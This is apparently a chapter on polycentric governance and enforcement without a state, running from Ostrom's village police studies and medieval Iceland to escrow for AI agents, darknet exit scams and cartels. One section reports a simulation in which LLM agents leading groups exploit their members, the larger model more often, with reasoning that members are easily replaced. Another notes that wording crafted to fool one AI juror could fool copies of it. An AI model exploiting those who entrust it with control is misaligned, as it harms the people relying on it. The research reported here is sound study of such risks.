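Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* compared two poor Black villages, Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, with three similar neighbourhoods in Chicago. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on its police and paid part-time officers $1.60 an hour. Chicago spent more than 14 times as much on policing each neighbourhood. Yet on seven measures of people's experience with crime and the police, the villages did about as well on four and better on three. Their small forces did rely on a larger one, the county sheriff's, for investigations and laboratory work.

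### Whether exit explains the results

These studies compared police forces of different sizes but did not measure whether anyone left or threatened to leave. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that small forces put more of their officers on patrol, lose less information between layers of command and have leaders residents can reach. None of these explanations depends on residents leaving or threatening to leave.

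Exit looks even less important in the Chicago villages. Ostrom and Whitaker point out that dissatisfied white residents of a big city could move to a suburb fairly easily, while housing segregation kept most Black residents from doing so. The villagers got comparatively good service although they had few other places to go. Their control over their own police, through officials who lived among them, explains that service better than exit does.

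A national survey from 1966 fits the theory of exit better. Among city residents in the highest income group, 64 per cent of white respondents gave the police the top rating for paying attention to complaints, compared with 8 per cent of Black respondents. Ratings generally rose with income among white residents but not among Black residents. Perhaps the police took more care to please people who could afford to move and whom other towns would accept. But racial discrimination by the police could produce the same pattern even if nobody moved.

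In *Community, Public Services and Responsiveness*, Elinor Ostrom (1974) argued that officials with the power to coerce can always ignore what citizens want. She cited James Q. Wilson's surveys of Chicago police sergeants before and after five years of reforms meant to make the force more professional. The share of sergeants who thought it important to be liked by the citizens they dealt with fell from 80 to 60 per cent. She proposed, among other things, having large and small forces serve the same area.

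Later studies suggest that community policing was generally ineffective once American police forces adopted it widely, according to *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system* (Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili, 2015). The paper attributes this to the interplay of federal, state and local agencies, which put federal priorities ahead of local ones and militarised the police. This does not refute the earlier surveys, because a community policing programme is not an independent village force. But if the paper's explanation is right, a larger authority can take over the work of smaller ones without abolishing any of them.

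### Choosing a chieftain in medieval Iceland

American towns compete under state and federal courts, but Iceland's competing authorities had no state above them from about 930, when settlers founded a general assembly called the Althing, until 1262–64. Iceland had no king, army or police. A few dozen chieftains held authority, and every farmer who headed a household had to attach himself to one of them.

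A farmer could choose which chieftain to follow and could switch once a year. In return for the farmer's support, the chieftain was expected to protect him and help him in lawsuits. Two neighbours could follow different chieftains, because a chieftaincy was a set of personal ties and not a territory. It was also private property, which its holder could sell, share or leave to an heir.

The assembly made law, and disputes went to courts of farmers picked by the chieftains. The one paid official, the lawspeaker, recited a third of the law from memory each summer. No official investigated crimes or carried out sentences. If a man wounded his neighbour, the case would run roughly as follows.

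1. The victim summons the attacker and brings the case to an assembly.
2. The court hears both sides and awards compensation.
3. If the attacker pays, the matter is over.
4. If he refuses, the victim can have him declared an outlaw. Anyone may then kill him without owing compensation, and nobody may shelter him.

Constantin emphasises in *Non-State Courts* that outlawry in such systems punishes people for defying a judgment, not for the original wrong. Most offenders can therefore return to good standing by paying, as a cheat can in the merchant model. Icelandic law was harsher for some serious crimes, such as killing, where outlawry was the prescribed penalty. Many of those cases still ended in a settlement.

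Constantin also explains how a court that cannot use force can stop a feud. Suppose two players of the cheating game follow tit-for-tat, each copying the other's last move. If one cheats by accident, each keeps punishing the other for the last punishment. In a variant called contrite tit-for-tat, a player who cheated first accepts one round of punishment and then cooperates again. This works only if both players agree on who was in the wrong, and a court's public judgment can settle that.

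### Selling a claim to someone stronger

A poor farmer might win in court but be too weak to collect from a powerful neighbour. Icelandic law let him transfer his claim to someone else, who could then prosecute the case and keep the award.

Suppose the claim pays 100 if collected. The farmer has a 10 per cent chance of collecting it, so it is worth 10 to him. A chieftain with armed followers has an 80 per cent chance, so it is worth 80 to him, less his costs. If the chieftain buys it for 40 and his costs are below 40, both of them gain, and the attacker can no longer count on the farmer being too weak to collect.

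David Friedman, an advocate of stateless institutions, thinks this answers the objection that private enforcement leaves the poor defenceless. Somali clans offered a weak man less protection, because it depended mainly on the strength of the kin he was born to.

The price depends on how many buyers there are. If several chieftains want the claim, they may bid it up towards 80, but if only one lives within reach, he can offer 11. If the wrongdoer is the strongest chieftain in the region, there may be no buyer. The farmer's freedom to change chieftains and his right to sell a claim therefore lose their value when a few people acquire most of the chieftaincies.

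### How a few families took over

Icelandic law did not effectively stop one man from acquiring several chieftaincies, and during the twelfth century some families accumulated them. By about 1220, half a dozen families held nearly all of them. Their leaders controlled whole regions, where a farmer had little choice but to follow the local lord.

These families then fought each other for about 40 years, in a period named after one of them, the Sturlungs. King Håkon of Norway made several of their leaders his retainers, and each tried to use the king against his rivals. A rival's men killed one of these leaders, the historian and poet Snorri Sturluson, in 1241 after he had fallen out with the king. Håkon also gained chieftaincies as their holders surrendered them. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders swore allegiance to the king and agreed to pay him tax.

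### Whether the system destroyed itself

Friedman names two immediate causes of the collapse. Wealth and power became concentrated, and the idea of kingship arrived from abroad. Chieftains had once fought over who owed what to whom, but now they fought over who would rule Iceland. He also argues that the violence was modest by modern standards, citing an estimate of 350 deaths over the last 52 years in a population of about 70,000. That is roughly 10 deaths a year per 100,000 people, close to the American murder rate when he was writing in the 1970s.

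The comparison favors Iceland because the Icelandic estimate covers deaths in the conflict, and so probably leaves out many ordinary killings, while the American figure covers murders of every kind. The Icelandic estimate also leaves out the burned farms, the maimings and the fear. Still, Iceland's political order lasted more than 300 years, which is a long time for any political order, and the civil war took up only the last few decades.

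Roderick Long, who shares Friedman's sympathy for private law, blames the tithe, a church tax that Iceland adopted in the 1090s. Many chieftains owned churches and could keep a large part of the tithe paid to them. A farmer who changed chieftains still owed the tithe. Suppose a chieftain's only income was 100 a year from his followers. If a tenth of them left, he would lose a tenth of his income. If he also received 300 a year from tithes, the same departures would reduce his income by only 2.5 per cent.

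On this account, a tax that people couldn't escape ruined a system that had depended on choice. Critics think people were never that free to choose. A chieftain who lived several days' ride away could not protect a farmer from a hostile neighbour. The legal right to change chieftains was therefore worth most to those who lived near more than one. Critics also think the system itself concentrated power. Anyone could buy chieftaincies, and each purchase made the buyer better able to win lawsuits, attract followers and buy more.

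The tithe probably weakened the farmers' hold over their chieftains. But more than a century passed between its introduction and the civil war, and during that time the Icelanders had no means of breaking up a family's holdings. Norwegian ambition explains who ended up ruling Iceland better than it explains why so few Icelanders were in a position to hand it over. So even if outside forces started the concentration of power, the legal order had no way to stop an authority that kept growing.

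Vincent Ostrom thought the American constitution offered such a defence. It divides power among bodies that can block one another, and none of them can change the constitution alone. The defence also depends on citizens who will defy an unlawful order and risk punishment. He did not think a special enforcer could replace these checks, because nobody could then hold the enforcer to the rules.

Gogłoza, in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, notes that medieval Iceland has attracted modern anarchists, who tend to look for historical examples of stateless societies. Iceland shows that people can choose among authorities for centuries without a state, but also how that choice can disappear in practice while the law still grants it.

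### Why larger groups are harder to hold to account

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models the same problem and tests it on AI agents. Each agent can govern itself or join a group and hand control to the group's leader, called a centre. The centre may then exploit its members, but they can leave.

Every group pays a fee of 1 per round, which its members share equally. An agent on its own pays the whole fee. A member other than the centre also loses 0.6 per round because it has given up control. The centre can take 0.4 per round from any member. Members can leave only after every fifth round, and after each round the game continues with probability 0.99.

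An agent that joins a pair saves 0.5 of the fee but loses control worth 0.6, so joining is not worthwhile. Joining a group of three is worthwhile because it saves 0.67. Larger groups are better still, as long as the centre is honest.

For the centre, taking 0.4 from one member for five rounds is worth about 1.96, allowing for the chance that the game ends. If that member then leaves and nobody replaces it, the centre pays a larger share of the fee for the rest of the game. Its share rises from a third to a half in a group of three, but only from 1/30 to 1/29 in a group of 30.

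| Group size | Member's gain from joining an honest group, per round | Centre's total loss if one member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The centre gains 1.96 from exploitation whatever the size of the group, so the threat of exit deters exploitation in groups of up to seven but not in larger ones. Groups of three to seven are therefore both attractive and accountable to their members. Dividing thirty agents into groups of this size requires at least five centres, since four groups of seven hold only 28, and allows at most ten.

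These limits depend on how easily members can leave. Groups of up to 16 would be accountable if members could leave after every round. The limit would be three if they had to stay for 20 rounds, and four if exploited members noticed and left only a quarter of the time. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment with Chilean fishers that fits this pattern. The fishers often formed a single group when monitoring was cheap, but split into many smaller groups when there was no monitoring.

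### What thirty agents did

The researchers then ran ten simulations of 20 periods, with five rounds in each period. Each simulation had 30 agents that used GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. Five simulations had a centralised start, with one agent in charge of all the others. In the other five, every agent began on its own. Any exploited member had to leave its group at the end of the period and could not rejoin immediately, though it might get the chance later.

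Mukhopadhyay and colleagues called a period polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members. Of the 200 periods, 117 were polycentric, 55 in simulations that started centralised and 62 in those that started decentralised. All ten simulations had such periods, but none stabilised. Groups grew, sometimes to 14 members, then exploited their members, lost them and formed again.

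The label describes the sizes of the groups, not how their centres behaved. Agents spent 25 to 29 per cent of their time in groups of three to seven. After the first period, centres exploited members 53 per cent of the time in the simulations that started centralised and 42 per cent of the time in the others.

Forming groups saved the agents money overall, but centres received 92 per cent of the combined gains after a decentralised start and 104 per cent after a centralised one. The 104 per cent figure means that the other members were collectively worse off than if each had stayed on its own.

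Part of the centres' share of the gains comes from the payoff structure, because a centre doesn't bear the loss from giving up control. Even an honest centre would receive 83 per cent of the gains in a group of three, though only 36 per cent in a group of seven. The exploitation rates are therefore clearer evidence of abuse than the division of the gains.

Simulations that started centralised did somewhat worse on all these measures. There were only five simulations of each kind, so the difference may be partly chance, but it is what one would expect if a dominant authority's effects last after its members are free to leave.

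### When a centre can replace its members

In the model, a centre never replaces a member it loses, though in the simulations it could. If the centre of a group of seven found a replacement one period later, it would lose about 0.11 from the departure instead of 2.26, far less than the 1.96 it gains from exploitation. Even in a group of three, it would lose only 0.78. If replacements came that quickly, exit would not protect members in a group of any size worth joining.

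This probably explains much of the exploitation, and some agents gave it as a reason. The researchers showed GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the 1,988 situations in which Luna had decided whether to exploit. Sol began new exploitation in 42 per cent of them and Luna in 32 per cent. In groups of three to seven, Sol did so in 31 per cent and Luna in 21 per cent.

In 440 of these situations, Sol chose to exploit and Luna did not. Luna's explanations mostly concerned the higher fees it would pay after losing members, while Sol's mostly concerned how soon others would replace them. A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice, but Sol's made sense in a game where members often came back. More capable centres may therefore be worse for their members wherever members are easy to replace. The researchers didn't run a whole population of Sol agents, which might have learned to avoid one another's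 groups.

Agents that are easy to copy are also easy to replace, so a marketplace that mistreats a hundred agents loses little if another thousand are waiting to join. Its members would have more influence if many left together, or if a bad record put off newcomers. In the simulations, newcomers had no warning because agents could not see whether a centre had exploited others.

The simulated agents had one advantage over Icelandic farmers, because the software released every exploited member and no centre could keep members by force or buy up a rival's group. The experiment therefore tests how well exit works when the software guarantees it, not whether agents could keep the right to leave once a few centres were strong enough to take it away.

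### Many centres running one model

Leaving also helps only if another centre would behave differently. Suppose there are five centres, and each exploits its members 30 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, all five will exploit their members at once about 0.2 per cent of the time. If they always make the same decision, they will all do so 30 per cent of the time, and a member who leaves one centre because of exploitation will be exploited at the next one too.

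Centres that run the same language model could come close to this second case. Because they have the same training, they may respond alike to the same incentives and share blind spots. An update to the model could also change them all at once. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that formally independent centres may act alike, but they did not test whether centres running one model make the same choices at the same time.

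Using different models would probably help, though perhaps not much. Luna and Sol made the same choice about exploitation in 66 per cent of the situations they both saw. If their choices had been unrelated, they would have agreed in about 53 per cent.

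## Escrow, self-executing contracts and agreement on what counts as a breach

Threats to leave, to boycott or to record a breach do not deter an agent that its operator will delete after one job. The threat of losing property it has already handed over can still deter it, because the loss would come during the current deal.

### Deposits

Suppose a seller in the cheating game leaves a deposit D with a third party and forfeits it if they cheat. The seller still gains 1 by cheating, so D = 1 is enough to deter it. This holds even at δ = 0, and even if the seller can get a new name for nothing.

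The third party has to decide whether the seller cheated and will sometimes get it wrong. If a cheat loses the deposit with probability p, and an honest seller loses it with probability f, honesty is at least as good as cheating when

**(p − f) × D ≥ 1**

With an accurate judge (p = 0.9 and f = 0.1), the deposit has to be at least 1.25, and mistakes then cost an honest seller 0.125 per deal on average. With a poor judge (p = 0.6 and f = 0.4), the deposit has to be at least 5, and mistakes cost an honest seller an average of 2 per deal, more than the 1 each side gains from honest trade. If the judge does no better than chance, no deposit is large enough.

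Deposits also tie up money. An agent that does 50 jobs at once, with a deposit of $100 on each, needs $5,000 that it can't use for anything else. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal in which insurers put up the deposits in return for premiums. An insurer would lose the deposit if an agent it covered misbehaved, so it would have a reason to inspect agents and charge risky ones more.

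### Buying a translation through escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. With a self-executing contract, or smart contract, a program on a blockchain holds the payment instead. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, specifies this kind of escrow for jobs between agents.

Consider again the agent Alder, which took $500 for a translation and delivered gibberish. Under the draft standard, the purchase would go as follows.

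1. The buyer's agent creates a job with a description, a deadline and a named evaluator, who will judge the work.
2. The two agents agree on a price of $500, and the buyer's agent pays it into the contract.
3. Alder submits a fingerprint of the finished file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text.
4. The evaluator approves the work and the contract pays Alder, or the evaluator rejects it and the contract refunds the buyer.
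5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

Software can check some of the terms of this deal but not others.

| Term | Can software check it? |
|---|---|
| The buyer has put up $500 | Yes, because the contract holds the money |
| Alder submitted something before the deadline | Yes, from the blockchain's record |
| The buyer received the file that Alder submitted | Partly: the buyer can match a file to the fingerprint, but the contract has no record of whether the file arrived |
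| The file is in French and about the right length | Yes, with an ordinary program |
| The translation is accurate and reads well | Not reliably, so someone has to judge |
| The evaluator decided in good faith | No, and the draft has no appeal |

A translation can have a valid fingerprint and still be gibberish. Escrow stops Alder from taking the money before anyone has looked at the work, but Alder's payment now depends on the evaluator.

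The draft lets the buyer act as evaluator. Suppose the translation is worth $600 to the buyer and Alder has already sent the file. The buyer gains $100 by approving it but $600 by rejecting it, because the buyer gets the $500 payment back and keeps the file. A buyer who doesn't expect to need Alder again would reject the work, so Alder would be foolish to do the translation.

An independent evaluator removes this temptation, because the buyer can't withdraw the money alone once the contract holds it. But Alder could offer the evaluator $100 to approve gibberish, and the basic standard doesn't require evaluators to put up a deposit. In the developers' forum thread on *ERC-8183*, one participant proposed choosing evaluators by a weighted lottery and confiscating the deposits of those who judge badly. The deposit would have to exceed what an evaluator could gain from corruption, and someone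 would have to decide which judgments were bad.

The buyer can also attach a "hook", an extra program that runs at each step and can block it. If a hook blocked approval until the deadline, the buyer would get a refund even though the work was good. Crapis and colleagues advise buyers to check their hooks for faults, but sellers need to check them too.

Code can handle a whole deal when both parties are exchanging digital tokens. In one of the draft's examples, an agent that exchanges currency can't submit its work until it has deposited the new currency. A program can count the tokens, so the evaluator could be a program. The contracts that did so well in *CoopEval* were also easy to automate, because payments depended only on moves that the experimenters' software recorded.

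Even promoters of self-executing contracts allow for disputes that the code does not settle. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) proposes a system in which agents license data to one another on the Story blockchain. Each licence has separate entries for what the code enforces, which country's law applies and how the parties will settle disputes, for example by arbitration.

### What happened on online black markets

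Online black markets have tested escrow among people who use pseudonyms and can't take a dispute over a drug deal to court. Typically, the buyer pays the market, which passes the money to the seller once the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. Buyers also rate sellers. Escrow and ratings protect buyers and sellers from each other, but not from the market's operators.

In an exit scam, the operators close the site and take their customers' money. *Counterfeits on Darknet Markets* (2022) notes that operators sometimes control the escrow too, which lets them steal more.

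*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) covers 31 markets that had sent and received about $4.2 billion. Seven were still active. Of the 24 that had closed, 12 ended in exit scams, in which the operators shut the market and stole users' money. Police had raided nine others, and administrators had closed the remaining three voluntarily.

An example shows why an operator might wait years and then steal. Suppose a market handles $1 million of trade a week, charges 5 per cent and holds each payment for two weeks. The operator earns $50,000 a week and holds about $2 million of other people's money at any time. If police have a 2 per cent chance of closing the market each week, the operator can expect 49 more weeks of fees, worth $2.45 million, and would make more by staying honest. If the risk rises to 5 per cent, the operator can expect only 19 more weeks, worth $950,000, and would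 make more by stealing. Growth doesn't remove the temptation, because fees and escrowed money grow together.

A recent case fits this reasoning. Police seized one large market, Archetyp, in June 2025, and a bigger one, Abacus, went offline within weeks. In *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, TRM Labs concludes that the operators probably took the money, but allows that police may have secretly seized the market. The same doubt may apply to some of the 12 exit scams in the larger study, which relied partly on forum posts to determine why markets closed.

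The count of closures doesn't measure how many individual deals went well, and the markets kept attracting customers despite the thefts. Escrow and ratings can evidently support a lot of trade between strangers who have no court to turn to. But a legal marketplace for AI agents would face no police raids, and victims of theft could probably identify and sue its operator. The rate of theft on black markets is therefore a poor forecast of theft on legal ones, though it is a better guide to what might happen if an agent marketplace's operator were also anonymous.

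A contract like the one in *ERC-8183* offers some protection against this kind of theft. Apart from an optional fee, the money can go only to the buyer or the seller. A corrupt evaluator can send it to the wrong party but can't keep it, unless the evaluator is secretly the buyer or the seller. This protection depends on the program having no back door.

### Why a boycott needs a public source of judgments

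Escrow needs only one judge per deal, while a boycott needs many people to agree that someone deserves it. The medieval merchant model avoids this difficulty by assuming that everyone agrees on what counts as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, instead assume that each buyer has a private view of what counts as a breach, which nobody else can learn with reasonable effort.

Suppose a seller deals with two buyers, Ann and Ben, in every round. Each pays 10 in advance for goods that cost 5 to supply properly, so the seller earns 5 from each. Occasionally he can save the 5 by supplying one of them with worthless goods. At δ = 0.6, he will do this if he would lose only that buyer for the next round, which would cost him 3, but not if he would lose both, which would cost him 6. A boycott therefore deters him only if the buyer he treated well joins in.

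If Ann complains, Ben can't tell whether she has a fair grievance, and the seller may have had no way to know she would object. Hadfield and Weingast solve this by adding a public institution that classifies acts as wrongful or not but has no power to punish anyone. Both buyers boycott the seller for one round after any act the institution calls wrongful, whoever the victim was. The seller can predict this, so he avoids those acts.

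Ben has a reason to give up a round of trade over a wrong done to Ann if this helps deter the seller from cheating him too. Suppose good deliveries are worth 20 to him and the seller has a chance to cheat him in 30 per cent of rounds. If nothing deters the seller, Ben earns an average of 4 a round. If the institution treats a share r of the acts he considers wrongful as breaches, deterring those acts raises his average to 4 + 6r.

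Suppose also that boycotts will end for good if Ben doesn't join this one. At δ = 0.6, staying out is worth 4 now and 4 in every later round, or 10 in total. Joining is worth nothing now and 1.5 × (4 + 6r) later, so Ben joins if r is at least 0.44. At δ = 0.9, an r of 0.07 is enough. People may therefore be willing to enforce rules they often disagree with, as long as the rules protect them often enough.

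The institution's judgments must be public and stable, so that people can predict them, and general enough to cover new cases. They must also come from a single source, or at least one final authority, because otherwise Ann and Ben might boycott over different acts. Hadfield and Weingast argue that these features, which philosophers associate with the rule of law, make scattered punishment possible.

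The model's weakest assumption is that one abstention ends all boycotts. That is reasonable for two buyers who both know that neither can succeed alone. In a market with a thousand buyers, one abstention would hardly matter, and the second-order free-rider problem would return. The history also supports the model less than Hadfield and Weingast suggest. They cite medieval Iceland, gold-rush California and the law merchant as legal orders without central enforcement, but public courts soon backed the miners' rules and had long backed the law merchant at the Champagne fairs.

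### Whether AI agents share a classification

AI agents don't yet have a common source of judgments. Another participant in the *ERC-8183* thread pointed out that the draft sets no format for evaluators' findings, so records from two evaluators who judge the same type of job can't be compared. A trader who reads both records can't tell which seller did worse.

Agents can disagree about what counts as a breach even when they all have the same written rules. In Ye and Steinhardt's study, two language models that applied the same policies disagreed about who had broken them. Agents that each interpreted the rules for themselves might therefore boycott different sellers.

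Agreement on what counts as a breach is also not enough to enforce a norm. The models in *CoopEval*'s reputation games had an undisputed public record but apparently didn't expect one another to act on it.

### Conventions that form and are overturned

Perhaps agents could develop a common classification by themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models can agree on something much simpler, which of ten letters to pick. They repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair picked a letter, and both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five rounds and didn't know that they belonged to a larger group.

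With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. All four models are now old.

Groups often favoured a particular letter even when single agents had no initial preference. In one test, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose Q and M about equally often at first. After two failed rounds in which an agent had played M and then Q, it chose M 85 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this pushed the group towards M. A developer who tested only single agents could therefore fail to predict which standard a population would adopt.

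The researchers then added agents that always played the other letter. The share of such agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a small minority may be enough to replace one convention with another, while the reverse change needs a majority. In rare cases, a group that can't replace a convention directly can do so by first adopting a third one.

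Whether committed agents can overturn a convention depends on their positions in the network as well as their number. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 10,000 agents, based on recorded response patterns from four models. In the most uneven network, a few agents had many partners and most had only a few. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention there was 3 per cent if they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were scattered at random and 35 per cent if they held the least-connected positions. A busy evaluator or a large marketplace would hold a well-connected position.

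Choosing a letter is far easier than deciding what counts as an acceptable translation. No agent had a stake in which letter won, whereas sellers want lenient standards and buyers want strict ones. The results on committed minorities are worrying for self-government because one operator could buy enough accounts to form such a minority. If names cost $5 each, 1,600 of 10,000 accounts would cost $8,000. If such a group could shift an informal standard, that standard would lack the stability that Hadfield and Weingast's model requires.

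### Proposed courts for AI agents

Several proposals would give agents a recognised judge. They differ in who appoints the judge and what makes the loser pay.

| Proposal | Who appoints the judge | What makes the loser pay | Use in real disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow with an evaluator | The buyer, when creating the job | The contract already holds the price | Early deployment, with no clear record of contested cases |
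| Network of tribunals | The parties, in their contract | Other members charge the loser extra | None; a proposal |
| Decentralised jury | A lottery | The escrow pays out as the jury decides | Yes, in a dispute between a person and an organisation |
| AI overseers with human review | Ideally an independent body | The system can freeze transactions | None; a proposal |

The arrangement in the first row is the most developed for agents. One participant in the *ERC-8183* thread welcomed the first live deployment they knew of and described two automated evaluators running on a test network. Running an evaluator does not show that it can settle a dispute in which both sides have something to lose.

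*Justice in a Vacuum?* (Pentland, Mahari and South, 2023) proposes a network of tribunals. Suppose Alice owes Bob $400 under a tribunal's award and refuses to pay. Every other member of the network then adds a charge to its dealings with her and passes the money to Bob. If the charge is 10 per cent and she does $1,000 of business with members each month, Bob receives the full $400 in four months. Members also charge anyone who refuses to take part, and then anyone who protects that person.

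Unlike a boycott, this compensates the victim and lets trade continue. But if the penalty stays the same at each step, punishment can spread through the network and discourage trade. If the penalty shrinks too quickly, members may ignore it. A large trader can also defeat the system, because a member who would lose $500 of business by charging him will pay a $40 penalty for sparing him instead.

Tribunals with more members can enforce their awards better, which attracts still more members, so one tribunal may come to dominate. Few people will join a new tribunal while it has too few members to enforce its awards. Pentland and colleagues conclude that a fully decentralised system doesn't currently appear feasible.

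Kleros, an online arbitration service, runs decentralised juries. Chaffer and colleagues describe one of its early tests, in which users submitted pictures to a list meant only for dogs. Kleros offered a reward to anyone who could get a picture that clearly showed a cat onto the list. A user called Ricky got a picture of a white cat in snow onto the list. Kleros refused to pay because it thought the cat wasn't clear enough, and the jurors sided with Kleros.

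Chaffer and colleagues see the case as an example of people settling the meaning of an ambiguous rule through a process open to challenge. The escrow also made the decision enforceable. But the winner had built the court, so the case is poor evidence that such juries are impartial. The dispute was over a prize, and neither side was an AI agent.

Human juries may be too slow for agents that make thousands of deals an hour. Researchers associated with Google DeepMind have therefore proposed three levels of oversight, which Chaffer and colleagues summarise. AI overseers watch for violations, automated controls pause transactions or isolate an agent, and human experts decide new or serious cases. Pausing an agent's transactions requires control of the system it uses, so the proposal fits a federated market better than an open environment.

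### Judges that run on the same model

Suppose five AI jurors each make the wrong decision in 20 per cent of cases. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong in about 6 per cent of cases. If all five run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong in 20 per cent of cases, the same as a single juror. A seller who finds wording that fools one of these identical jurors could use it to fool all five.

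Rewards for agreeing with the majority would not correct a mistake that jurors shared, because they would all collect the reward. Appeals would also help less if every court used the same model. Even with a single judge, a model that made a translation error might overlook the same error when judging the work.

Some selection rules could make the problem worse. Chaffer and colleagues discuss a design that reserves places on a judging committee for agents with high scores for "intelligence" and a good record of compliance. If one model led the rankings, copies of it could fill the committee. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes separate bodies to make rules, carry out work and judge it, with a "Judicial DAO" (an organisation run partly by code) at the top. Ruan works for the foundation behind the network that would host this system. The separation would be a weaker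 check if all the bodies ran on one model.

These dangers are reasons to use judges built on different models and to keep people available for appeals. Using different models would help less if they often make the same mistakes when judging.

### Rules built into protocols

All these courts act after a dispute begins. Some rules can instead be built into the protocol, the shared technical rules by which agents identify themselves, connect and pay. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that this may be the only way to govern some agents. Ordinary law has to be directed at a responsible person, but an agent's operator may be anonymous or unable to stop the program.

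Hu and Rong give the example of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that runs on Ethereum. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running. A rule in a protocol doesn't depend on anyone's obedience. Hu and Rong compare such a rule to the barrier in the middle of a motorway, which works whether or not a driver knows the law. Similarly, in *ERC-8183*, a seller can't collect the money without the evaluator's approval, whatever the seller intends.

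Hu and Rong also raise the main objection, that this moves power to the people who write protocols, maintain the software and make the hardware. Those people may be less accountable to the public than the regulators they replace. Hu and Rong therefore want protocols that are backed by legitimate authority, are transparent and open to challenge, and let no group dominate the others.

A protocol's designers can have a lot of power over who bears a loss. Under *ERC-8183*, the buyer gets the money back if the evaluator never responds, even if the seller did the work. Suppose this happens in 2 per cent of 10,000 jobs worth $500 each. Buyers then get $100,000 that would have gone to sellers under the opposite default. The rule is meant to keep buyers from losing their money permanently when an evaluator disappears. But it also means that the designers decided who bears the loss in every such case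 before any buyer or seller had agreed to a deal.

Sellers who dislike the rule can look for another protocol, but they need buyers who will move with them. Cheats can leave too, because a protocol constrains only its users. In May 2026 Hu and Rong described *ERC-8183* and a related standard for agent identity as neither mature nor widely deployed, so the standards did not yet have much power to exclude anyone.

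Hu and Rong point out that governments can still regulate the people who build this infrastructure, even when they can't reach the agents that use it. Such regulation would make protocol authors more accountable, but it would also give the rules state backing.

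## Order among members and harm to outsiders

A protocol that agents cannot evade will enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. We can judge how well a norm is enforced by how often members break it and what happens to those who do, but to judge whether the norm is good, we also have to look at how it affects people who had no part in making it. Xeer, for instance, often kept the peace between clans while treating women and weak clans unfairly. Price-fixing is a simpler case because the agreement makes money only by harming outsiders.

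### A cartel in bottled water

Suppose two neighbouring sellers pay $1 for each bottle of water. Every day 100 customers buy one bottle each from the cheaper seller, and split evenly if the prices are the same. Customers will pay up to $1.40, and prices move in steps of 10 cents.

If the sellers compete, the price can settle at $1.20. Each sells 50 bottles and earns $10 a day, and neither would gain by cutting the price to $1.10. If they agree to charge $1.40, each earns $20 a day. A seller who breaks the agreement by charging $1.30 gets all 100 customers and earns $30 that day, while the other earns nothing.

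These are the payoffs of the cheating game multiplied by ten. If the sellers respond to any undercutting by returning to $1.20 permanently, the agreement holds when δ ≥ 1/2, as honest trade does. If sellers discover a secret discount only with probability q, the agreement holds when q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, which is the condition for a boycott. So repeated dealing, shared records and punishment protect a cartel (a group of sellers who agree not to compete) just as well as they protect honest traders.

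Honest trade benefits both sides, while the cartel's extra $20 a day comes from customers, who each pay 20 cents more. In most real markets, some customers would also stop buying, and those lost sales would benefit nobody.

Escrow would work for the cartel too. Each seller could deposit $10 a day in a smart contract that confiscates the money if the seller's posted price falls below $1.40. That removes the gain from undercutting even at δ = 0. A program can easily read a price but can't reliably judge a translation, so self-executing contracts may be better at policing cartels than the quality of work. The sellers could still offer secret rebates, and a contract on a public blockchain would give prosecutors convenient evidence. But the program would still carry out the agreement, whereas courts in many countries enforce ordinary sales but not price-fixing.

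### What merchant guilds did with their trust

Guilds, which were associations of people in the same trade, lasted for centuries in much of Europe. In *The Economics of Guilds*, Sheilagh Ogilvie (2014), one of the critics of the Maghribi and Champagne stories, examines guilds' effects on competition, commercial security, contract enforcement, product quality, training and innovation. She accepts that guilds sometimes did things that may have helped economic growth, but argues that in every one of these areas their behaviour makes most sense as an effort to secure monopoly profits for members. She therefore disagrees with the economists who have often cited merchant guilds as proof that close-knit networks benefit everyone.

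In her account, guilds negotiated exclusive legal privileges from rulers and other political elites, and gave them part of the profits in return for enforcement. The water cartel shows why guilds needed that enforcement. The two sellers can deter each other from undercutting, but a newcomer who charges $1.20 has no share in the cartel to lose. The two could drive the newcomer out only with a price war that would hurt them too. If a ruler will keep newcomers out, the sellers can pay him $8 of their extra $20 a day and still be $12 better off.

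The main reply is that guilds protected traders from rulers. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that a ruler who robs one foreign merchant loses little if only that merchant stays away, but a great deal if the whole guild does. However, each member is tempted to break an embargo, because a merchant who trades while the others stay away has little competition. They suggested that monopoly rights at home helped guilds enforce embargoes, since a member who broke one could lose his share of the monopoly.

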